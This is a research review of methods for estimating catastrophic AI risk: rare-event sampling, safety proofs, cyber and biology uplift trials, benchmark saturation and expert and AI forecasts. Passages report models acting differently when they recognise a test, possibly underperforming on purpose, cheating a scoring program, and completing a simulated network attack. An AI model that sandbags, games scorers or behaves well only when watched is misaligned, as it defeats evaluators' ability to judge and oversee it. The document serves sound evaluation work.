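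Importance sampling gave more accurate estimates than this extrapolation from activations, and both did better than ordinary sampling. But Wu and Hilton used the true probabilities to adjust each method's estimates before scoring them, partly because many estimates were zero. A tester estimating an unknown risk could not make that adjustment. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared the methods on the same models without the adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while extrapolation from activations tended to overestimate.

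Parulekar and Liu also tried breaking a rare event into a series of more common ones. Their program generates many sets of activations, keeps those in which the target token comes closest to having the highest score, makes varied copies of them and repeats the process. If one set in ten is kept each round and the token scores highest after nine rounds, its probability is 0.1<sup>9</sup>, or 1 in a billion. The estimates were less biased than those from the older extrapolation, although some were far too low because the assumed distribution of activations did not match the real one. Which method did better depended on how heavily they penalised underestimates. The older extrapolation did better under a heavy penalty because it erred on the high side, which an analyst assessing a catastrophe might well prefer.

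Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied whole answers rather than single tokens in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose its most likely next token. When they let it choose tokens at random and sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

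To avoid drawing so many samples, they made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its activations in a direction associated with harmful answers. They sampled from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Jones and colleagues mostly used fixed sentences, but a harmful answer can take many forms, so these estimates could be used instead.

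Angell and colleagues needed access to the models' weights, which outside testers of a closed system usually lack. They also used another AI model to judge which answers were harmful, and tested only single exchanges. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that needs no unsafe version of the model. It samples from the original model and uses more of the sampling budget on unfinished answers that seem informative. According to the paper, the analysis of rare events in language models "remains at an early stage".

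The Alignment Research Center has continued to look for ways to estimate probabilities without sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that analyses a network's structure mathematically and needs much less computation than sampling for the same accuracy. But the result is for simple, untrained networks with random weights, and a trained language model is much harder to describe mathematically.

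All these estimates depend on knowing what inputs the model will receive. When Angell and colleagues reworded the harmful requests without trying to defeat the safeguards, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, their estimate for the model Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Nobody could check the lower figure by ordinary sampling, but the higher one is large enough to matter in practice.

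A tester can allow for a limited change in the inputs. If no input is more than *K* times as likely in real use as in the assumed distribution, the true failure rate is at most *K* times the estimate. Suppose the saboteur's code has 16 characters, each a digit from 0 to 9 or a letter from a to f. A random string of 16 such characters matches it about once in 18 billion billion tries. That estimate would be correct for random strings but useless against an attacker who types the code every time, because *K* would be about 18 billion billion.

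Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution so broad that it gives every possible input some probability. This could reveal that a dangerous input exists, if the method can detect extremely small probabilities. It would not show how often people will send that input.

### Proving a limit on harm

Mathematical proof can cover every possible input, including ones that nobody would think to test. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose building AI systems that come with a proof of safety. Their approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is correct.

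Suppose an AI system controls a power grid. The world model would contain equations for how electricity flows and how equipment fails. The specification might require the chance of a blackout affecting more than a million people to stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. The verifier would have to show that this holds for every command the system could issue in every situation the world model allows. Such a proof would also cover a system that fails only when a hidden code appears in its inputs, or one that behaves well only during tests.

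Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a weaker guarantee, either a proved upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification or an estimate of such a limit that converges as the verifier uses more computing power. Regulators could then set a maximum frequency for harms of each size, much as they could with Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. As engineers understood the theory better, the rate fell below 0.4% per decade. Bridge engineers can rely on well-tested physics, but an AI system that talks to people would need a world model that predicts how they respond.

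In the power-grid example, the system might also send messages to human operators. If the world model leaves these out, a misleading message could lead an operator to disconnect a line and black out a city, even though the proof contains no mistake. The specification can also be incomplete, since one that limits only large blackouts would permit a small one that cuts power to a hospital. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are difficult to define formally.

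The world model's own uncertainty limits what a proof can achieve. Let *ε* be the proved limit on the chance of harm if the world model is right, and *δ* the chance that it is wrong in a way that matters. Then

P(harm) ≤ *ε* + *δ*.

Even if a proof puts *ε* at 1 in a million, the total risk could still be about 1% if there is a 1% chance that the world model is badly wrong. Reducing that chance, *δ*, requires evidence about the world, which the proof cannot provide. Such evidence is scarce for rare disasters, for the reasons given above.

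Dalrymple and colleagues try to reduce this problem by using several world models and making them cautious. A model must cover every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate what could happen. A cautious model can have many errors and still give a valid limit, as long as it includes the dangerous possibilities. But it may rule out useful actions, and someone still has to think of the effects it should include.

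Researchers often have an AI system learn its world model from data, because writing one by hand is impractical in complicated settings. Yu (2026) reviews this work in *Towards Safe World Models* and concludes that accurate predictions alone do not show that a learned model is safe to use. Small errors in observation, memory or prediction can lead to unsafe decisions, and can persist when the system updates its model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that AI agents should learn world models in a form that a verifier can analyse. It presents this as a vision for the next generation of agents, and cites partial results such as methods for measuring how much accuracy a simplified model loses.

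Proof is most promising for systems with a narrow task and a well-understood environment, such as a controller that can only open and close valves. A general-purpose chatbot acts through the people who read its answers, so a proof would need a world model that includes them. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) consider provable assurances the most dependable kind, and use order-of-magnitude bands for their estimates where there is no proof (*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*).

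## Controlled experiments: capability tests and trials with human users

Nobody can yet prove that a general-purpose chatbot is safe, so most of the evidence comes from experiments. Capability evaluations, or capability tests, measure what a model can do under set conditions. Human uplift trials measure how much a model helps people compared with ordinary tools, such as a search engine. Both provide evidence for only a few steps of a risk model.

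Developers tend to begin with the experiments that take the fewest resources. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes how developers compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model they consider safe enough. If the new model scores higher, they may test whether it can supply a skill that would-be attackers lack, such as laboratory technique. If it can, they simulate a large part of an attack and measure how often it succeeds.

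Quick comparisons with human experts have become less useful as models have improved. Developers could once argue that a model was safe because it did worse than experts on biology questions. But in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems. A model that outperforms experts on such questions might still be of little use to an attacker, and only longer, more realistic experiments can show whether it would help one.

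### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from a first look around to full control, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

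Ten attempts leave the true success rate very uncertain. For three successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7%, the rate at which three or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, to about 65%, the rate at which three or fewer would. For six successes, it runs from about 26% to 88%. If both versions had the same success rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 37% of such comparisons. Better evidence of progress comes from a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before the newer version did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

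How much this uncertainty matters depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. An attacker who can retry freely and succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. With a 7% success rate, the chance is still about half. On a real network, however, a failed attempt may alert defenders, who can then lock the attacker out.

AISI notes that its simulation has no active defenders, lacks common defensive software and does not penalise Mythos Preview for actions that would set off alarms. The model also starts with access to the network and explicit instructions to attack it. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but does not claim to know whether it could attack well-defended ones.

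Failures in such tests can also mislead. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on the computers that run physical equipment. The earlier version of Mythos Preview did not complete it, but the model got stuck among the network's ordinary office computers, so its failure is little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

The largest trial of AI help in a physical biology laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. The first group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet but had AI tools blocked. The models ran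 without the filters that developers normally use to stop dangerous biology questions.

Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together modelled the laboratory work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group the samples came from.

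Hong and colleagues preregistered completion of all three core tasks as their main outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with either AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

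The trial does not show that the models posed no risk. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but far fewer people finished. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. By a standard formula, a trial would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

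AI appeared to help with parts of the work. About 69% of the AI group grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the internet group, and those with AI did so about six days earlier on average. When Hong and colleagues divided the four later tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them.

After seeing how few people had finished, the team combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that interval. For all three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). Multiplying a success rate of 6.6% by the ends of that interval would give about 5% and 15%.

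This does not establish uplift either. Hong and colleagues chose the analysis after the trial, and both intervals include a ratio of 1, which would mean no effect. In the statistical model, the probability that AI made no difference or worsened performance on a typical task was about 15%. The most useful result may be the upper limit, which makes a fivefold or tenfold uplift unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models under these conditions.

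The conditions differed from those of a real attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, whereas an attacker would have to obtain equipment and materials. Participants also never had to combine the tasks into a complete project. On the other hand, an attacker might spend more than eight weeks on the work or learn to use the models better.

A large uplift in laboratory skill might raise the overall risk by much less. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey about possible repeats of the trial. The forecasters expected a fivefold uplift to go with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Nobody has tested that relationship, but it would make sense if laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles.

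### Trials with newer models

A trial on this scale takes too long to inform most releases. A researcher who helped run the trial, writing for METR, reports that it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new frontier models came out during the trial. The researcher proposes running a large trial about every six months and using the results to check the quicker tests that developers run in between.

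That schedule works only if the developer can still tighten its safeguards after release, so it does not suit published weights.

By early October 2026 nobody appeared to have published a comparable laboratory trial with that year's models. Trials of planning are easier to run, because participants only have to write. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Amazon ran with an unnamed model before releasing it. In that trial, 527 people with limited scientific training planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks for an imaginary attacker. The goal was at least 100 casualties or, in the nuclear case, the theft and transfer of material.

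Some participants used the model from the start, some had only a search engine, and others wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used AI. Gupta and colleagues counted the uplift as material if any score rose by at least a tenth of its scale and the rise was statistically significant. Both conditions had to hold for new plans and for revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and they no longer did after Amazon retrained the model and updated its filters.

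A strict standard like this reduces false alarms but can miss real effects. A model that greatly helps people write new plans, but not revise old ones, would pass. Gupta and colleagues found that the two effects can differ, and that they went in opposite directions in at least one field. The trial also showed that judging the quality of a model's answers is a poor substitute for measuring uplift. Experts judged that the model gave expert-level instruction for 19% to 69% of the plans, depending on the field, and some of these fields showed no material uplift.

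Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores for likely success are the experts' guesses. Trials at other companies have the same limitation. Anthropic ran two biology uplift trials with Claude Mythos Preview, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic scenario, but neither involved laboratory work. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues tested only novices, so it does not show how much AI would help a trained scientist. METR expects trials with expert teams to be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in new research is difficult to define.

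### Tests that understate ability

Most tests limit how many tokens a model can process, so a model that fails may simply have reached the limit. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised these limits and let models submit answers repeatedly. For each attempt, they recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first reached its best score. For tasks that a model either solves or fails, this gives a curve, *S*(*t*), the percentage of attempts that succeeded within *t* tokens.

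The effect of a larger budget varied greatly between tests. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, raising the budget from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added about 12 percentage points to the average score, although this test used only 12 problems. On a set of software tasks whose usual limit was already about 16 million tokens, nearly doubling the limit added only 0.3 points.

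McFadyen and colleagues also calculated how fast each curve was still rising at the limit, or cap:

*g* = [*S*(cap) − *S*(cap/2)] / log<sub>10</sub> 2.

Here *g* is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. For example, if a model solves 60% of tasks within 25 million tokens and 63% within 50 million, *g* is about 10. The team took a value below 1 to mean that the curve was levelling off. On short hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of the five models tested were still improving at 100 million tokens.

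A low budget cap can hide progress between models as well as ability. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early as the budget grew, while the newer ones generally kept improving. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the whole curve of performance against budget and comparing models at the same budgets. An analyst can then use the low-budget end of the curve for an attacker with little money and the high-budget end for a well-funded one.

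The curve also depends on whether the model is told which attempts failed. On a test of expert knowledge, letting the model answer repeatedly raised its success rate by 25 points when it was told whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points when it was not. A hacker often finds out at once whether an attack has worked, but someone planning a biological attack may not, so for biological attacks the 9-point gain is probably the better guide to how much repeated attempts would help.

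Human trials can also understate a model's ability, because people may not know how to get useful help from it. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, though a model might have spotted a problem in one. Participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on computer-based biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But the models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not using the models' full capabilities. Researchers can check for this gap by also testing the model alone, and narrow it by training participants for longer. A developer that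 plans to publish the weights must also consider what users could achieve by retraining the model.

### Models that recognise a test

Researchers can sometimes tell when a model has recognised a test, because many models write out their reasoning before they answer and may note in it that the situation looks like an evaluation. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that such remarks had risen from 2% to 20.6% of cases during one OpenAI training run. They also found that models were less likely to misbehave covertly when they believed they were being tested.

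A simple calculation shows when this becomes serious. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate *r* when it thinks a situation is real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, testers will observe a rate of

*r*(1 − *a*).

With *a* at 20.6%, the true rate is about 1.3 times the observed rate. It is 10 times the observed rate if the model recognises 90% of tests, and 100 times if it recognises 99%. The calculation assumes the model recognises all kinds of test equally well. If it more easily recognises tests that tempt it to do something extreme, the results for the worst behaviour will be the least reliable.

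Testers can make their tests more like ordinary use, for instance by basing them on real tasks. They can also report results separately for cases in which the model did not mention a test, or remove any such mention from its reasoning and see whether its behaviour changes. None of these methods is conclusive, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The share of cases in which it mentions a test is therefore only a lower limit on *a*.

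A model that recognizes it is being tested could also distort capability tests by deliberately doing badly to appear less dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum recommends checking whether a low score comes from deliberate underperformance or a refusal to answer, before treating it as evidence that the model lacks the ability.

### Tests that have become too easy

When a model succeeds at nearly every task in a test, the test can no longer measure how capable the model is. This has happened with tests of time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. Testers measure length by estimating how long each task takes a human expert. METR mainly uses a 50% success rate for software tasks, and AISI has used 80% for cybersecurity tasks.

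AISI's set contains only six tasks that take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps this low limit so that results are comparable over time, and acknowledges that it leads to underestimates of what the models can do. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

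When a model completes nearly all the test tasks, small changes in the results can have enormous effects on the estimated length of task it can handle. Suppose a tester has tasks of one hour and eight hours, and a model completes 95% of the one-hour tasks. The tester fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the success rates against the logarithm of task length, then extends it to the length at which the model would succeed half the time.

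| Success on eight-hour tasks | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 70% | 19 hours |
| 80% | 51 hours |
| 90% | 3,600 hours |

Moving from 80% to 90% multiplies the estimate by about 70, even though the tester has learned nothing about tasks longer than eight hours.

A model may cheat by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task, and the tester must decide how to count that attempt. In June 2026 METR obtained time horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted cheating. Counting cheating as failure lowers the estimate even though the model might have been able to do the task without cheating, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do.

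The lasting remedy is to build harder tests, and AISI is developing new simulated networks and adding active defences. Until such tests are ready, testers can report a lower limit instead of a single estimate, decide how to score cheating before they see the results, and publish the result under each scoring rule. A developer that had promised extra safeguards at a horizon of 10 hours would have to apply them to GPT-5.6 Sol under any of METR's three values. If it had set the threshold at 50 hours, the decision would depend on how it scored cheating.

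## Expert judgement and forecasts of catastrophe

Experiments test only a few of the steps between a capable model and a disaster, and nobody can stage a war between AI-controlled weapons as a test. Researchers therefore also use expert elicitation, a structured way to get probabilities from specialists. Their estimates for AI differ widely. Respondents to one survey put the chance of a catastrophe from AI systems with dangerous capabilities at 21.5% by 2030, while another panel of experts put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by then at 0.3%.

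### Asking specialists in rounds

In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their answers. Anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with a famous colleague. Reading the reasons also helps experts notice when they have understood a question differently from one another.

Saeri and colleagues, whose severity scale differs greatly from California's, ran three such rounds between September and November 2025. Their 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. The points an expert gave the top level are their percentage probability of catastrophe,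 which the scale defines as over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or similar intangible harm.

The experts did this for two scenarios. In the first, called business as usual, nobody adds new safeguards against AI risks. In that scenario, the experts' average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Dangerous capabilities, a category for AI systems skilled at deception, hacking, weapons design and the like, had the highest average, at 21.5%. Weapons and cyberattacks, where people deliberately use AI to cause harm, was second at 21.0%.

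In the other scenario, governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. Five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm (12% each), and inequality and the centralisation of power (11% each). The risk from competition between developers or states fell much further, from 16.6% to 7%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of these efforts short, and acknowledge that the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

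The 95% confidence interval for the 21.5% figure runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. It describes how much the average might vary between samples of similar experts, and it would be just as narrow if the experts were all wrong in the same direction.

Saeri and colleagues did not ask for an overall probability and warn readers not to infer one. An overall figure would depend on how much the risks overlap. If 18 catastrophes were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or about 85%. But one AI-designed weapon could count under several headings, in which case the total might be much closer to 21.5%.

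### Tournaments and panels

Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy, often measured by the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event happens, someone who gave it an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)<sup>2</sup> = 0.04, while someone who gave it 30% scores 0.49. People who have done exceptionally well in such contests, mostly on geopolitical questions, are known as superforecasters.

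The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. According to Rose Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in four stages of forecasting and discussion from June to October. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, reports that the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%.

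The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award the prizes, so they rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. This encourages honest effort if careful thought brings everyone closer to the truth. But if the whole group has the same bias, participants can best predict the group's forecasts by copying that bias.

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which answers new questions every few months. In May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 0.3% chance that by 2030 AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate medians for different rates of progress: 0.08% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 1% if it can by then match the best humans at mental and physical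 work. Much of the disagreement about danger may therefore come from disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

### Forecasts by AI systems

In September 2026 the institute began putting similar questions to language models, and it publishes the answers on a dashboard called the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes the method. AIRO uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark results, with only one from each family. The first four were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Every week each model searches the web and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The headline forecast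 is the median of the four.

| At least 10% of people die | Median expert, May–June 2026 | AIRO, 10 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Because of AI, by 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| Because of AI, by 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| Because of AI, by 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |
| From any cause, by 2050 | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 10% | 19% |

The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Because the median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, three of the models must have given at least 4.5%. Their agreement means less than it seems to, because the models can all read the same web pages, including the expert panel's published forecasts, and they come from only two companies, both of which make the systems in question.

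AIRO also includes conditional forecasts. Each model first forecast the top score on the Epoch index six months later. It then estimated the risk from AI by 2030 assuming a score at the 75th percentile of that forecast, which it had given a one-in-four chance of being exceeded. This assumption typically raised its risk estimate by a factor of 1.42.

ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting on ordinary questions, provides evidence of the models' accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. None of these systems is the AIRO ensemble, and a difference may exist that the test didn't detect. The institute also cautions that its human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison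 depends on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work and so has a commercial interest in the answer, raises the serious objection that some of the questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the AI systems may simply be copying the market price. Its *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked the ForecastBench entrants and found that 442 did worse than the market price and none reliably beat it. The superforecasters' median did not beat it either. A model that does well when it has a market price or plenty of data may do much worse on a global catastrophe, for which it has neither.

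### Forecasts that depend on a test result

Forecasts may be most useful to a risk assessor when they link a probability to something testers can measure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The institute also asked 22 leading generalist forecasters, whose answers were similar.

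The median expert's estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and to 1.25% on the separate assumption that AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The 1.25% estimate fell to 0.4% if developers kept the weights of frontier models closed and protected the models against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and if the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The 0.4% figure is a forecast of the measures' combined effect, so it does not show how much of the reduction came from keeping the weights closed, or whether the safeguards would work as well as expected.

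Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, a few months after the survey. This also matters for the 0.3% figure. A forecaster's overall estimate should be an average of her estimates with and without the capability, weighted by how likely she thinks the capability is. If her overall estimate is 0.3% and her estimate with the capability is 1.5%, she must think the capability has at most a one in five chance (0.3/1.5). Group medians need not obey this rule exactly, but the experts' baseline clearly relied on a view of AI progress that turned out to be wrong.

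The risk is not necessarily 1.5% now, because an expert who learns that a model has passed the test might decide that the test was easier than she had thought. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues offers some support for this, since only about 5% of novices with AI completed the three core tasks in the summer of 2025. The experts had associated the two conditions with roughly the same level of risk, but by then only one had been met, and the other, in which half of non-experts succeed, seemed a long way off.

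### From 21.5% to 0.3%

The Delphi study's highest figure is about 72 times the panel's figure for the same period. The researchers defined the events differently, as the forecasts below show.

| Event | Who gave the forecast | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or similar intangible harm, from dangerous capabilities | Delphi experts (mean) | To September 2030 | 21.5% |
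| The same, with pragmatic efforts to reduce the risk | Delphi experts (mean) | To September 2030 | 12% |
| An AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Panel experts (median) | To 2050 | 62% |
| An AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people | Panel experts (median) | To 2030 | 0.3% |

The panel's 0.3% forecast is for a catastrophe that kills about 800 million people. In the Delphi study, a catastrophe might kill a million people, or kill nobody but cause large enough financial losses. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions", but an expert could have given that estimate while considering only financial losses.

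The financial threshold may be fairly easy to reach. Saeri and colleagues raised it from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot, because some of the risks were already causing more than $10 billion of damage a year. An expert who added up losses over the whole period would need to expect only $20 billion a year to reach the new threshold. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, whether or not AI was involved.

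The panel's own answers suggest that the definition could explain nearly the whole gap. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 15% chance by 2031, which is 50 times the 0.3% forecast for the larger catastrophe.

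But many events that kill 50 people would fall well short of the Delphi study's thresholds. If only one in ten of the events the panel had in mind were large enough, the panel's comparable figure would be 1.5%. The difference in definition would then explain a factor of five and leave a factor of 14 unexplained. The panel's question also covers a single event, while the Delphi study's scale includes gradual damage, such as the loss of democratic institutions.

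Other differences in the questions probably explain less. The 21.5% figure assumes that nobody adds safeguards, whereas the panel forecast what would actually happen. If the panel expected pragmatic efforts, the right comparison is with 12%, which reduces the gap by a factor of 1.8. The answer format may also have mattered. Experts divided 100 points among five levels, so putting a single point in the top level gave it a probability of 1%, three times the panel's. This might help explain why no risk in the study fell below 5%, even with safeguards.

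The two groups also combined their answers differently. Suppose nine forecasters give a 0.3% chance and a tenth gives 20%. Their median is 0.3%, but their mean is about 2.3%. Saeri and colleagues reported means. A few high answers raise a mean most when respondents disagree sharply, and theirs disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe.

The mix of respondents may also have affected the results. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, especially about their own fields. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert's estimate of extinction risk was eight times the median superforecaster's. But superforecasters gave a higher probability than experts, 70% compared with 62%, to the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

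Some of the gap must be real disagreement, because people still differ widely when they answer the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project in which 22 people with opposing views discussed the danger at length. Both groups used the same definition of existential catastrophe (extinction or a comparable collapse). The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause one by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the results don't show how common such differences are. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) provides a broader measure, reporting that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, across all its questions, came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each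 expert's own uncertainty.

These explanations overlap, so their factors cannot be multiplied together. Multiplying a factor of 50 for the definition by 1.8 for the safeguards would give 90, which is more than the whole gap. The definition probably accounts for most of the gap, but confirming this would require asking both groups both questions.

A forecast with a lower probability can still imply more expected deaths. A 0.3% chance of 800 million deaths comes to 2.4 million expected deaths, while a 21.5% chance of one million comes to 215,000. The worst disasters in either category could kill far more than the minimum used here, and some in the Delphi study's category would kill nobody. Even so, a government that looked only at the percentages could easily misjudge which forecast called for more action.

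### Are the numbers fit for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works here.

One way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, called a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the comparisons forecasters have tried for AI, such as the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine. Another way is to calculate the risk from a trusted theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from huge asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that relates size to frequency. There is no such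 theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it.

Forecasts of catastrophe rest on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the reasons that participants gave in the 2022 tournament and found speculation that anyone might offer and hardly any quantitative models. The participants had discussed their forecasts for months and could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to companies using such forecasts privately. But they argue that a government that restricts open-weight models because of a forecast burdens people who could reasonably reject that forecast, and owes those people a better explanation.

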